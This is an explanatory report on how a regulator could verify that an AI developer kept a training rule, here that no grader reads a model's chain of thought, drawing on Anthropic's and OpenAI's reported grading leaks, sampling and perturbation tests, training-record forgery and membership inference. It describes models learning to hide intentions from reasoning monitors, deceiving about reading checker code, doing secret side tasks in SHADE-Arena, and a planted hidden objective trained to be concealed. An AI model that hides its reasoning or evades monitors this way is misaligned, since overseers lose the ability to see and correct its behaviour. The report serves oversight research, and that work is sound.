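# Verifying from outside that an AI developer correctly applied a mandated training procedure

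## What would a regulator have to establish?

Verification of AI training means checking, from outside a company, whether it trained a model the way a law or regulator required. A mandated training procedure is any step or prohibition that such a law imposes on how developers train their models. The verifier is whoever checks the developer's claim, whether a regulator, auditor or inspector. Research on the problem is recent. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a system of chip inspections, with nuclear safeguards as its precedent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, examined more than 20 mechanisms that governments might combine.

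A regulator would have to establish how the model was trained, and testing the finished model does not settle that. Baker and colleagues point out that if a model turns out to be easy to misuse, outsiders may want to know whether someone trained its safeguards away or whether the safeguards never worked. Watching the data centre from outside is not enough either because, as Shavit notes, training for a beneficial purpose and training for a criminal one need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data.

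### How a frontier model is made

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. A training run is one continuous process of adjustment from a starting point to a saved result, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment during the run. The companies behind the most capable ("frontier") models publish little about how they train them, so the clearest view comes from two families of smaller models whose makers released nearly everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of the Allen Institute for AI, and *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the work of two Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing centre.

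Pretraining comes first and takes longest. The developer runs the model through trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words), adjusting its weights to better predict each next token. In fine-tuning, the developer then trains the model to imitate example conversations, and often also to favour the better of two answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

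The grader can be a program or another model. Xu and colleagues used programs for this stage. One compared mathematical answers with known solutions, another ran the model's code against test cases, and others checked whether a reply obeyed the constraints in the prompt. The smaller Apertus model made about a million attempts over 480 rounds of adjustment. Many current models write out their reasoning, the chain of thought, before they answer or act.

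| Stage | What the model learns from | What the stage leaves behind | Time for Olmo 3 Think, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Trillions of tokens of text | Data mix, code, settings, loss logs, intermediate checkpoints | About 47 days |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example conversations | The examples and their origins, a checkpoint for each setting tried | About 2 days |
| Preference tuning | Pairs of better and worse answers | The pairs, any judge's instructions and scores, checkpoints | Several days, with an unstable cluster |
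| Reinforcement learning | Scored attempts at tasks | Task prompts, grader code, checkpoints and, if anyone kept them, the attempts with their scores | About 5 days, then 21 more for version 3.1 |

Shavit calls the full record of a training run the training transcript. It consists of the data in order, the code and settings with their random seeds, and the checkpoints along the way. Developing a model usually involves several runs, some of which are abandoned. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, tried four learning rates at once for supervised fine-tuning and kept the best result. A verifier therefore has to work out which runs led to the released model.

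### The example rule

A regulator might, for example, require that no grader see the model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning. Developers follow this rule voluntarily because they read the reasoning to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that this can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. A model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide its reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from several leading laboratories, raises this danger.

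Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, also list optimisation against a monitor among the things that can make what a model writes a less reliable guide to what it does. Anthropic accidentally trained against the chain of thought more than once, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Not everyone thinks the rule against such training should be absolute. Korbak and colleagues find it plausible, though far from clear, that some supervision of reasoning would make models safer. A verifier can check whether the developer followed the rule without settling that dispute.

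### Five claims inside "the developer complied"

Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that a developer's declarations are accurate, that the declared activity follows the rules, and that the developer left nothing undeclared. For a training procedure, it helps to split these three checks into five claims.

The rule must be precise enough for a regulator to tell when a developer has broken it. Baker and colleagues limit their methods to rules that can be stated as measurable properties of models, data and code. The example rule is less precise than it looks because "see" is ambiguous. Some developers penalise long reasoning, for instance, and it is unclear whether a program that only counts the tokens in a chain of thought "sees" it. Korbak and colleagues treat shortening the reasoning as direct supervision of it. They also describe indirect pressure, in which human raters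 read the reasoning and their ratings shape a reward model that scores only final answers. The reasoning then influences the reward even though no grader in the reinforcement learning stage sees it.

Naming the training stage in a rule can also create a loophole. After reinforcement learning, Xu and colleagues ran a preference stage in which a judge model scored new answers. A developer that let such a judge read the reasoning could argue that the example rule did not apply because the stage had a different name. A tighter draft might forbid giving any token of the reasoning to any program, model or person whose output affects the weights. That would cover the token counter, the raters and the preference judge. It would not remove every indirect effect, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so pressure on the answer can also change the reasoning.

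Next, the verifier must establish that the developer carried out the required step, which in the example rule is a filter that removes the reasoning before an attempt reaches the grader. This requires evidence that the filter was in the code that ran, which may differ from the code the developer handed over. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) points out that a provider could present a false or partial training set or procedure, and outsiders would have no way to know. Retraining the model from the declared code and data would not expose the deception, because even identical code and data can yield different weights.

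The regulator would also have to establish that the filter worked on every attempt and for every grader. Apertus 1.5 drew its reinforcement learning tasks from thirteen datasets. The markers around the model's reasoning had two written forms, and Xu and colleagues report that training data, reinforcement learning parsers and serving software repeatedly used different ones. A filter that looks for only one form would let reasoning in the other through, quite possibly without an error message. Such silent faults are common. The team's first pretraining run for the smaller model lacked whole categories of English web text, mathematics and code because the files were scattered across personal directories with no single manifest. The team restarted the run after falling test scores revealed the fault, but a leak of reasoning to a grader might not lower any score.

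Completeness means that the verifier was shown all the relevant training. Otherwise a developer could follow the rule in one run and bypass or undo it in another. After releasing Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues continued their best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days, on 224 processors, to make Olmo 3.1. A verifier who had checked only the original five days would have missed most of the reinforcement learning behind the later model. By the team's figures, those 21 days used roughly a tenth of the processor time of pretraining, so the stage that the example rule governs can be a small part of the total. Its size matters because Baker and colleagues design their methods for training that uses thousands of chips for months. They would expect to verify a rule covering 90 per cent of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily one covering all of it, since a developer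 could break the stricter rule with a small amount of computing.

A regulator would also need to know which earlier models shaped the model's reasoning. Redwood Research warn that if a developer uses an affected model to start off a later model's chain of thought, the later model could partly inherit obfuscated reasoning. Apertus 1.5 learned some of its reasoning from examples rewritten by another organisation's model, Qwen3.6-27B. A full account of how Apertus developed its chain of thought would therefore have to cover training that its Swiss developers did not control.

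The last of the five conditions, model identity, is that the model in use is the one whose training the verifier checked. Aguirre and Millet describe a fraud in which the provider deploys a different model from the one the auditor certified. A mismatch can also be accidental, as when a conversion tool at Apertus silently dropped a setting and the converted checkpoints performed worse than the originals. Developers also keep adjusting models after release, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Under the example rule, one later round of training with a grader that reads the reasoning would be enough to invalidate a correct certificate.

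A developer can cheat if the regulator verifies even one of these claims poorly. Baker and colleagues similarly say that their own scheme is roughly as likely to catch a violation as its weakest part is.

### Three kinds of developer

How much evidence a verifier needs depends on the kind of developer it is checking. A careless developer intends to follow the example rule, but a faulty parser passes reasoning to a grader and nobody notices. This developer keeps honest records, so a verifier who looks in the right place can find the mistake. A corner-cutting developer discovers the fault halfway through, doesn't want to repeat weeks of training, and releases the model without mentioning it. Aguirre and Millet expect such temptations even without malice, because competition gives developers reasons to under-report how much training went into a model and how many unplanned changes they made.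 A determined deceiver breaks the rule on purpose, perhaps to make the model's reasoning look harmless to outside monitors, and prepares records that hide the violation from the verifier.

The verification literature mostly assumes a covert adversary, a model it takes from cryptography. Cryptographers used to work with two models of a dishonest party. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should, and a malicious one may do anything at all. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, added a party that will cheat in any way it can, but only if it is likely to escape notice. They had in mind companies and governments, for which the embarrassment of being caught would be too damaging. They measure a protocol's strength by its deterrence factor, ε, where honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε.

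The probability of detection, ε, need not be close to 1 to deter cheating. Suppose a developer gains G if its cheating goes unnoticed, and forfeits that gain and loses a further L if caught. It then benefits on average from cheating only if (1 − ε)G is greater than εL. If ε is one half, any penalty larger than the gain removes the incentive. If ε is one tenth, the penalty has to exceed nine times the gain. Weaker checks also need much less computation. Aumann and Lindell's protocol for ε = 1/2 is only a constant factor slower than one that is secure only against semi-honest parties, while protection against malicious parties required far more computation.

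Shavit models an AI developer as a covert adversary. This model fits the corner-cutter well. It may also fit a determined deceiver, but one with more skill and money, so the same inspection achieves a much lower ε. It does not fit the careless developer, which does not know that it is breaking the rule. Penalties cannot deter a violation that the developer is unaware of, though they may still persuade it to check its own work.

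Recent technical work assumes that a dishonest trainer would have extensive control over the training process. *OVIG* (2026), a method for checking a training provider's work, assumes that the provider controls the hardware, the dataset and the production of the evidence, and knows the verification rules in advance. It also assumes that the provider cannot alter the evidence after submitting it or predict which parts the auditor will examine. *Training Witnesses* (2026) gives its untrusted trainer control of the training script, data pipeline, memory and storage, and assumes only that the trainer cannot break standard cryptography. *OVIG* does not aim to detect every deviation, however. Audits can also miss deception. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit confidence, and only the highest rules out material deception by the company. In January 2026, they judged that the top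 two levels were not yet feasible.

### Bans, duties and judgement

The difficulty of verification depends as much on the form of the rule as on the developer's character. A duty requires the developer to do something at least once. Shavit, for example, imagines a law that requires developers to give a risky model a round of safety fine-tuning. To show compliance, the developer needs one authentic record of that round and a link from it to the model in use. Later training might have undone the effect, so the completeness of the training record still matters somewhat, but the verifier knows what to look for. Baker and colleagues accordingly expect that a verifier could skip or simplify some checks for positive claims about how a developer used its chips.

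One record of a compliant training run is very little evidence that a developer has obeyed a ban. The regulator must establish that every record shows compliance and that no records are missing. Shavit proposes ruling out a forbidden run partly by showing which runs did happen, until those runs account for the chips' activity.

The rarer a fault is, the more training attempts a verifier must inspect to find it. If a fault exposed the reasoning to a grader in 1,000 of a run's million attempts, a verifier who inspects about 3,000 attempts at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one exposure. If the fault affected only ten attempts, the verifier must inspect about 260,000 for the same chance. Both figures assume that the million records are genuine and that no second run exists. A regulator might prefer to tolerate a few exposures, but it has little basis for choosing how many.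 Korbak and colleagues say that researchers do not yet understand how much pressure on the reasoning is safe.

A legislature can make a ban easier to check, for example by also requiring developers to log the exact text that the grader received on every attempt. A gap in the log would then itself be a breach, much as Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as an indication of guilt. The requirement would still not catch runs that the developer never declared.

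A program can search such a log for reasoning in the graders' inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. A rule against "undue pressure" on the chain of thought could not be checked this way, and neither could a duty to instil good values. Xu and colleagues, for example, trained the smaller Apertus model, in its last stage, to follow a published charter. An inspector could confirm from the records that this stage took place, but two honest inspectors might disagree about whether the model had adopted the charter, and a developer that had cut corners could use such disagreement to defend itself. But rules that a program can check may fail to capture their purpose, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge. Under the example rule as first worded, a developer could produce a log that showed no violations and still have trained its reward model on the ratings of people who had read the reasoning.

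## Do developers themselves know whether they followed their own procedure?

In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that graders had, apparently by accident, read the chain of thought during reinforcement learning despite both companies' efforts to prevent it. If a regulator had asked beforehand, each company could have declared, mistakenly but in good faith, that it had followed the example rule.

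### Anthropic's repeated leaks

The earliest of Anthropic's cases concerns Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, was reviewing Anthropic's assessment of the risk that the model might commit sabotage. It asked how much pressure during training could have made the model's chain of thought harder to monitor, and its questions helped Anthropic notice that its own staff had misunderstood one another on the subject (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). Redwood Research concluded that oversight during training had reached Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether it wanted to avoid this.

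In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to the system card of Claude Opus 4.5, the document it publishes with a new model, to clarify that it had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025). That may well have been true of Opus 4.5, but it would have been false of the next model, Opus 4.6, whose training contained two separate errors. Anthropic found the smaller error in time to report it in the Opus 4.6 system card. According to Redwood Research, that error exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01 per cent of attempts, most of them near the end of training.

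The larger error went unnoticed until Anthropic was assessing a later and much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) disclosed that reward code had access to the chain of thought in about 8 per cent of that model's reinforcement learning attempts. The faulty tasks involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. In some cases the reasoning reached a preference model, which scores answers by how well people would like them. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, though Anthropic gave no percentage for either.

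Anthropic named a second exception to its practice. Some of its fine-tuning examples came from earlier models' transcripts, and the filters that selected them had access to the reasoning. The example rule covers only reinforcement learning, so it would not forbid this, but a developer reporting under the tighter draft in the previous section would have had to declare it.

Four months later, Anthropic revised its figures in its August risk report, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The new estimates are 5.1 per cent for Mythos Preview, 2.7 per cent for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 1.4 per cent for Opus 4.7, 0.27 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 0.2 per cent for Opus 4.6. Mowshowitz describes them as lower bounds. They count exposed attempts that Anthropic then trained on, which may be why the figure for Mythos Preview is lower than in April. Anthropic also admitted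 that it had found more leaks after believing almost all of them were gone. According to a news item on Webull, a share-trading platform, Anthropic intends new controls to bring exposure below 0.1 per cent.

Anthropic's view of the harm also changed. In April it said it did not know whether the exposure had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. It did report a higher success rate on SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model attempts a secret side task without being caught. On transcripts with long chains of thought, the rate had risen from about zero in previous models to about 3.8 per cent. By August, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic believed the leaks had made the model's reasoning substantially harder to monitor, citing SHADE-Arena as evidence.

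Redwood Research guess that Anthropic missed this through several models because many groups were building training environments (each a type of task together with its grader) in parallel, and nobody was responsible for keeping the reasoning out of all of them. Anthropic did check environments before training, but it was looking for rewards a model could win by cheating and for mismatches between the prompt and the reward. The check found many faults, but Anthropic had not measured how many it missed.

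Two other errors described in the August report suggest that whether a developer notices a mistake depends heavily on whether it has visible symptoms. While training the model that became Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic accidentally taught it to carry out bad behaviour that the data should only have taught it to report. According to the report, as quoted by Mowshowitz, that version was about twice as likely as Mythos Preview at a comparable stage to continue harmful text written as the start of its own response. Anthropic corrected the data and restarted training from a point before the error. Anthropic had also misconfigured the filters that should have kept a set of transcripts about deceptive models out of its training data, and nobody noticed for several generations of models. A leak of reasoning to a grader is more like the filter error, because it can happen without lowering any score.

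Redwood Research point out in Anthropic's defence that the company rested little of its safety argument on readable reasoning, so protecting it was not a top priority. A legal requirement would presumably change that, but effort alone may not be enough. Before OpenAI made its own disclosure, Redwood had congratulated it in the same post on apparently keeping its graders away from the reasoning. They had heard that some OpenAI staff were working hard on this, and OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to write down their intentions to misbehave.

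### How many attempts would an inspector have to read?

Redwood Research argue that Anthropic could have caught the 8 per cent error with little effort by taking 100 random attempts and checking whether the exact text that the reward function or reward model received contained any reasoning. The person checking would have to know that exposed reasoning counts as a fault, which was not a safe assumption given the confusion over Opus 4.

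The sample sizes in the previous section come from a formula. If a fault affects a share f of all attempts, a randomly chosen attempt is unaffected with probability 1 − f, and all n attempts in a random sample are unaffected with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of catching the fault at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to the known cases, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking.

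| Case | Share of attempts exposed | Chance that 100 samples catch it | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April estimate | 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| Mythos Preview, August estimate | 5.1% | 99.5% | 58 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% | 110 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% | 213 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% | about 1,100 |
| Opus 4.6, August estimate | 0.2% | 18% | about 1,500 |
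| Opus 4.6, smaller error | 0.01% (upper limit) | 1% | about 30,000 |

Redwood thought a few hours' work should have been enough to notice the larger error when it first affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but it was assuming that the 8 per cent figure applied to those models too. If the August estimate for Opus 4.6 is right, a check of 100 samples would probably have missed the error. An inspector would have needed about 1,500 samples, which would be tedious to read but easy to search with a program.

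These figures hold only if the records are genuine and the inspector has a random sample of all attempts. The inspector does not get such a sample if the developer chooses it or forgets that one team keeps its logs elsewhere. The calculation is therefore most useful for catching careless developers.

An inspector who knows something about how these faults arise can do better than random sampling. Anthropic's larger error was confined to particular environments. If a faulty environment leaks the reasoning on every attempt, reading one attempt from each environment will find the fault, however rarely the developer used that environment. Redwood Research also suggests checking especially influential parts of training more closely, such as the end, where the smaller Opus 4.6 error was concentrated. If that error had fallen entirely within the last 1 per cent of attempts, it would have exposed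 the reasoning in as many as one in 100 of them. At that rate, 100 samples from those attempts would have had a 63 per cent chance of revealing the error, compared with 1 per cent for 100 samples from the whole run.

Timing is harder to fix because, as Redwood acknowledge, there may be no representative sample to inspect before the first full training run with a new set of environments. The check might therefore come too late for that model and help only later ones. Redwood estimate that setting up a process that could catch most faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

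### Changing only the reasoning

Redwood also propose a test that doesn't require anyone to read the grader's input. The inspector takes a recorded attempt, rewrites the chain of thought, leaves the answer and all the actions unchanged, and has the grader score the attempt again. If the score changes, the reasoning is reaching the grader. Some graders' scores vary slightly between runs, so the inspector first has to measure that variation and then look for larger differences. A program can repeat the test over many thousands of attempts. The test would also catch leaks that a text search might miss, such as reasoning that reaches the grader in an unexpected format.

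However, the test detects whether the reasoning influences the grade, while the example rule forbids the grader to see the reasoning at all. A grader that receives the whole attempt but compares only the final number with a known solution would pass the test, even though the developer had technically broken the rule. An inspector applying the rule strictly would still need to check the grader's inputs.

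The inspector should also replace some of the original reasoning with incriminating text, because swapping one harmless chain of thought for another can miss a grader that penalizes only certain content. For example, a grader model that judges whether a spreadsheet is correct may give the same score for most chains of thought, but a lower one when the reasoning includes a plan to cheat. For an outside verifier, the practical obstacle is getting access to the developer's graders in working order, including any models they call.

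### OpenAI's scanner

OpenAI found its breach by building a system to detect training on the chain of thought and running it over past training runs. Grader models had read the reasoning during the training of several models it had already released. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* assesses OpenAI's account of the incident, which OpenAI had shared with Redwood in draft. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5 per cent of attempts. A developer can check past runs this way only if it has kept enough of its old code or logs, so a regulator might want to require developers to keep them.

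OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have done substantial damage. It found that access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the affected graders' scores. It also found that a monitorability score, which measures how well an observer can work out a model's behaviour from its reasoning, stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI re-ran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again found the monitorability score unaffected, but it did not re-run the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

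Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI. Their reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the concern the news would otherwise have raised about deploying these models. The evidence ruled out a large effect, which had been a real possibility.

A small effect of the reasoning on scores is much harder to exclude. OpenAI had shown that a grader that could see the reasoning agreed with one that could not about as often as two graders without access agreed with each other when their instructions differed slightly. Redwood's reviewer thought the two graders without access might plausibly disagree 3 per cent of the time. If so, the comparison could not rule out that access to the reasoning changed 1 per cent of scores. The test that changes only the reasoning has the same weakness when the grader is a model whose judgements vary.

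A small effect could still matter if it fell on the attempts that reveal a model's goals. Redwood Research describe a hypothetical case in which a model mentions a desire for power in 0.1 per cent of the affected attempts, and the grader lowers its score only in those. The model learns to stop mentioning the desire but otherwise reasons as before, so the monitorability score would not change. The model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do something harmful, but its developers would have lost a warning that it wanted power. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed something of this kind at perhaps 3 per cent.

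Whether weak pressure causes a real change depends on the amount of training, which OpenAI did not publish because the scale of its reinforcement learning is commercially sensitive. Redwood call this the most important fact missing from OpenAI's account. Their reviewer roughly guessed that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If the grader affected 1.5 per cent of them and the reasoning changed the grader's score in 1 per cent of those cases, the pressure would have acted on about 1.5 billion tokens. That could be more reinforcement learning than in almost any published research on how quickly such pressure damages monitorability.

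OpenAI had a partial answer from several experiments in which it deliberately let graders see the reasoning. All but one of these experiments involved more affected samples than any of the released models. The properties of the reasoning that OpenAI measured, including how confident it sounded, did not change substantially. Redwood Research found this compelling for those properties but doubted that it carried over to rare admissions of bad intentions, which might respond to training at a quite different speed.

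Readers who trust OpenAI more will find its account more convincing, and Redwood's reviewer considered three levels of trust. A reader who assumes that every unknown would turn out in OpenAI's favour will find the account very reasonable. One who relies only on the evidence given will be somewhat less satisfied, because OpenAI's staff say in several places that something is fine without showing why. A reader who suspects that OpenAI selected its evidence to reassure the public should not be convinced at all. Redwood's own assessment was closest to that of the second reader.

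A regulator could accept the second attitude when a developer has reported its own mistake and has a good record. If the developer might be deceiving it, the regulator would have to adopt the third, and OpenAI's published evidence would not be enough. It would need at least the scale of the training and the grader comparisons themselves. Even in the easier case, where the breach is established, whether the regulator should demand retraining depends on an estimate of harm that the developer is much better placed to make than anyone else.

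### Keeping the rule may not protect the reasoning

Redwood warns against focusing too much on this one rule. In its review of the OpenAI case, it argues that other parts of training could plausibly harm the reliability of a model's reasoning more than OpenAI's accidental grading of a tiny proportion of attempts.

One route is the inheritance from earlier models discussed above. OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes models on the outputs of their predecessors, and Anthropic describe a long chain of such training. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of previous models, which had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Full compliance in the latest run would not undo what the model inherited from them.

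Another is the spillover from answers to reasoning noted earlier. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes an experiment in which a model could read the correct answer from the code that checked its work. When a judge model penalised it for mentioning this in its final output, it came to talk less about reading the code in both its output and its chain of thought. In most attempts it still behaved deceptively, for instance by claiming that it could not read the code. The experiments used small, artificial tasks, but they show that a developer can obey the example rule and still teach a model to disclose less in its reasoning.

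Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood suspects that something similar has happened in Anthropic's models. In the post on Anthropic's errors, Greenblatt guesses that these models put noticeably less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's models do, largely because of training, but that the accidental leaks are not the main cause. The models do not distinguish strongly between the space for reasoning and the space for answers, and they sometimes reason in the answer space, where graders are supposed to look.

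Even routine training settings may affect whether a model's reasoning matches its behaviour. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two reinforcement learning runs in which models learned to cheat on programming tasks. One run included a common penalty for drifting too far from the model's original behaviour. The model trained with that penalty gave reasoning that didn't match what it did, while the other model's reasoning was faithful. Two runs are weak evidence, and the researchers call their investigation preliminary. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds another cause, rewards that fail to capture what the developer wanted.

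The example rule forbids none of these. A regulator who ultimately wanted models to reason openly would have to examine the finished model as well as how the developer trained it.

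## Can the finished model show how it was trained?

A regulator might reasonably ignore the training process and test only the finished model. A model's behavior affects the public regardless of how the model was trained. Testing requires little more than sending the model questions, while checking a training procedure requires records and code that the developer would rather keep private. Rules about results also let developers adopt better methods, which a law prescribing today's training steps might soon prevent.

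This argument works well when the result is easy to measure. A regulator that wants models to refuse help with building weapons can ask for such help in thousands of ways and count the refusals. The example rule protects something much harder to measure. In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, researchers rewarded models partly according to a monitor that read their reasoning. Mild pressure made the models more capable and better aligned, but under too much pressure they kept cheating and hid their intent. The researchers warn that this is difficult to detect, and that developers may therefore have to avoid putting strong pressure on the reasoning.

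A test score is also a poor guide to how a model was trained. Anwar and colleagues studied models whose reasoning had become less informative through compression, through direct pressure from a monitor, or through generalisation from other training. A regulator could not tell from a low score alone which of these was responsible. Further training then restored much of what the models had lost, so a developer that broke the rule could repair its score before the regulator tested the model. A repaired model would be all the public needs only if the score measured everything that matters, and it could miss a model's rare admissions of bad intentions, as in Redwood's hypothetical case.

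### Different histories, same weights

Better tests would not entirely solve the problem, because different training histories can produce the same weights. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) reached this conclusion in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* while studying privacy law. European law lets people withdraw their data, so a company may have to make a model "unlearn" it and then prove that it did.

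Training proceeds in small steps. At each step, the developer takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one, which gives the direction in which changing the weights would most increase the model's error on that example. It then averages the gradients and moves the weights a short distance the opposite way:

new weights = old weights − η × (average gradient of the batch)

Here η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. A batch affects the weights only through its average gradient, so two batches with no examples in common can produce almost the same step, just as 2 and 4 have the same average as 1 and 5. A developer can therefore replace every batch in its training record that contained the withdrawn data with another batch that has nearly the same average gradient. The forged record has the same checkpoints and final weights, but the withdrawn data appears nowhere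 in it.

Thudi and colleagues count a training record as valid if recomputing each step gives a result within a small tolerance of the next recorded checkpoint. The tolerance is needed because computers round slightly differently. By that standard, the same weights can count both as trained on the data and as trained without it. They concluded that unlearning can be defined only as a process, so a company can claim to have run a particular algorithm but needs outside scrutiny to support the claim.

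The example rule can fail in this way without any forgery. Two developers could run reinforcement learning with the same starting weights, random seeds and tasks. The first obeys the rule by giving its grader only the answers, while the second's grader also receives the reasoning but awards exactly the same scores. Both runs end with identical weights, so no test of the finished models could distinguish them. If the reasoning did change some scores, the weights would differ, but they would still not show why the grader gave those scores, since a stricter grader that read only the answers might have had a similar effect.

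Forging a whole training record is harder than the theory may suggest. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, tested existing methods on small networks and compared the resulting errors with the rounding differences in an honest re-run. When the forger replaced an entire batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times larger than the honest differences in two common number formats, and about 100 times larger in a third, less precise format. Replacing one example in a batch of 100 sometimes reduced the error to the honest level in the third format, but not consistently throughout training. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, randomly chosen data will almost never work as a forgery, so a forger has to construct the data deliberately.

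These results reassure a verifier who holds the full record and can recompute its steps, but one who has only the final weights has nothing to recompute. Cryptographers have also proved that, for at least some kinds of model, a trainer can plant behaviours that no feasible inspection would find.

### Was this text in the training data?

The weights can still provide evidence on narrower questions. Membership inference tests whether a developer trained a model on a particular text. Training on a text usually makes a model better at predicting it, so the tester measures the probability the model assigns to each token. Some texts are easy to predict even without training on them, so stronger tests compare the model with a similar one that wasn't trained on the text.

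Researchers often report the result as an AUC, the probability that the test ranks a random training text above a random unused one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Some older benchmarks took their training texts from before 2017 and their unused texts from after 2023, so a test could score well just by detecting newer writing. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched the two groups on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. It ran 18 tests on the OLMo 2 models, the predecessors of Olmo 3, and the best tests averaged only 0.68.

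Other recent work has found similar results. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used a method that takes more computation because it trains many comparison models, and still found an AUC below 0.7 in practical settings. *CheckMIABench* (2026) also reports limited success on pretraining data.

The most carefully controlled study is *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026). The researchers repeated a 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2's training, replacing some of the data with one document, chosen at random, from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents. They could then compare the new model with the original, which was trained on the same data in the same order apart from the replacements. No real investigator would have such a nearly perfect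 comparison. Even with this advantage, their main test detected only 3.8 per cent of the documents inserted once, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of unused documents. More elaborate scoring, with a separate threshold for each type of document, raised this to 31.4 per cent.

At the lower rate, an accusation that a developer used a particular document would usually be wrong if the suspected practice were rare. Suppose a developer had used 100 of 10,000 suspect documents. The test would correctly flag about four of them and wrongly flag 99 of the others.

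Collections of documents are much easier to detect. With the near-perfect comparison, Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the model had trained on the inserted set, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With only the public checkpoint from before that stage, they needed 87. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, 89 per cent of the average effect remained. A regulator checking whether a developer had trained on a required large safety dataset could therefore get some evidence from the finished model, provided the regulator had an earlier checkpoint and comparable texts that the developer had not used.

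A developer could still dispute the finding. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that an accuser has to show how often the test would falsely implicate an innocent developer. That requires knowing how the same model would have behaved if it had not been trained on the disputed text, and outsiders cannot retrain a large commercial model to find out. Testing the model on texts it was not trained on is a poor substitute because they may differ from the disputed text in ways that affect the score.

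The developer might also forge a record as a rebuttal. In *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) constructed such records for at least 98.8 per cent of the examples in one standard image collection and 87.8 per cent in another, though the method failed for unusual examples. Suliman and colleagues later found this technique, among others, to be detectable.

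Zhang and colleagues accept evidence from random markers planted in advance. If a publisher adds a random nine-digit number to an article, a model that never saw the article has at most a one in a million chance of ranking that number among its 1,000 most probable out of the billion possibilities. A regulator that supplied a mandatory dataset could plant such markers in it, although a dishonest developer might train on the markers and little else.

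None of this helps much with the example rule. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own attempts, including the reasoning, whether or not the grader reads that reasoning. Membership inference could at best show that the reasoning was in the training data, which would also be true if the developer had complied.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Auditors can also look for the effects of training in a model's behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic tested how well this works by giving a model a hidden objective and asking four teams to find it (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*).

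The objective was to do whatever the model believed reward models score highly, even when users would not want it. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of these errors, and it began to exploit the other five. They also trained it to conceal the objective when questioned.

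| Team | Access | Researcher-hours | Found the objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Weights and training data, without one type of tool for examining the model's internals | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Questions to the model only | More than 70 | No |

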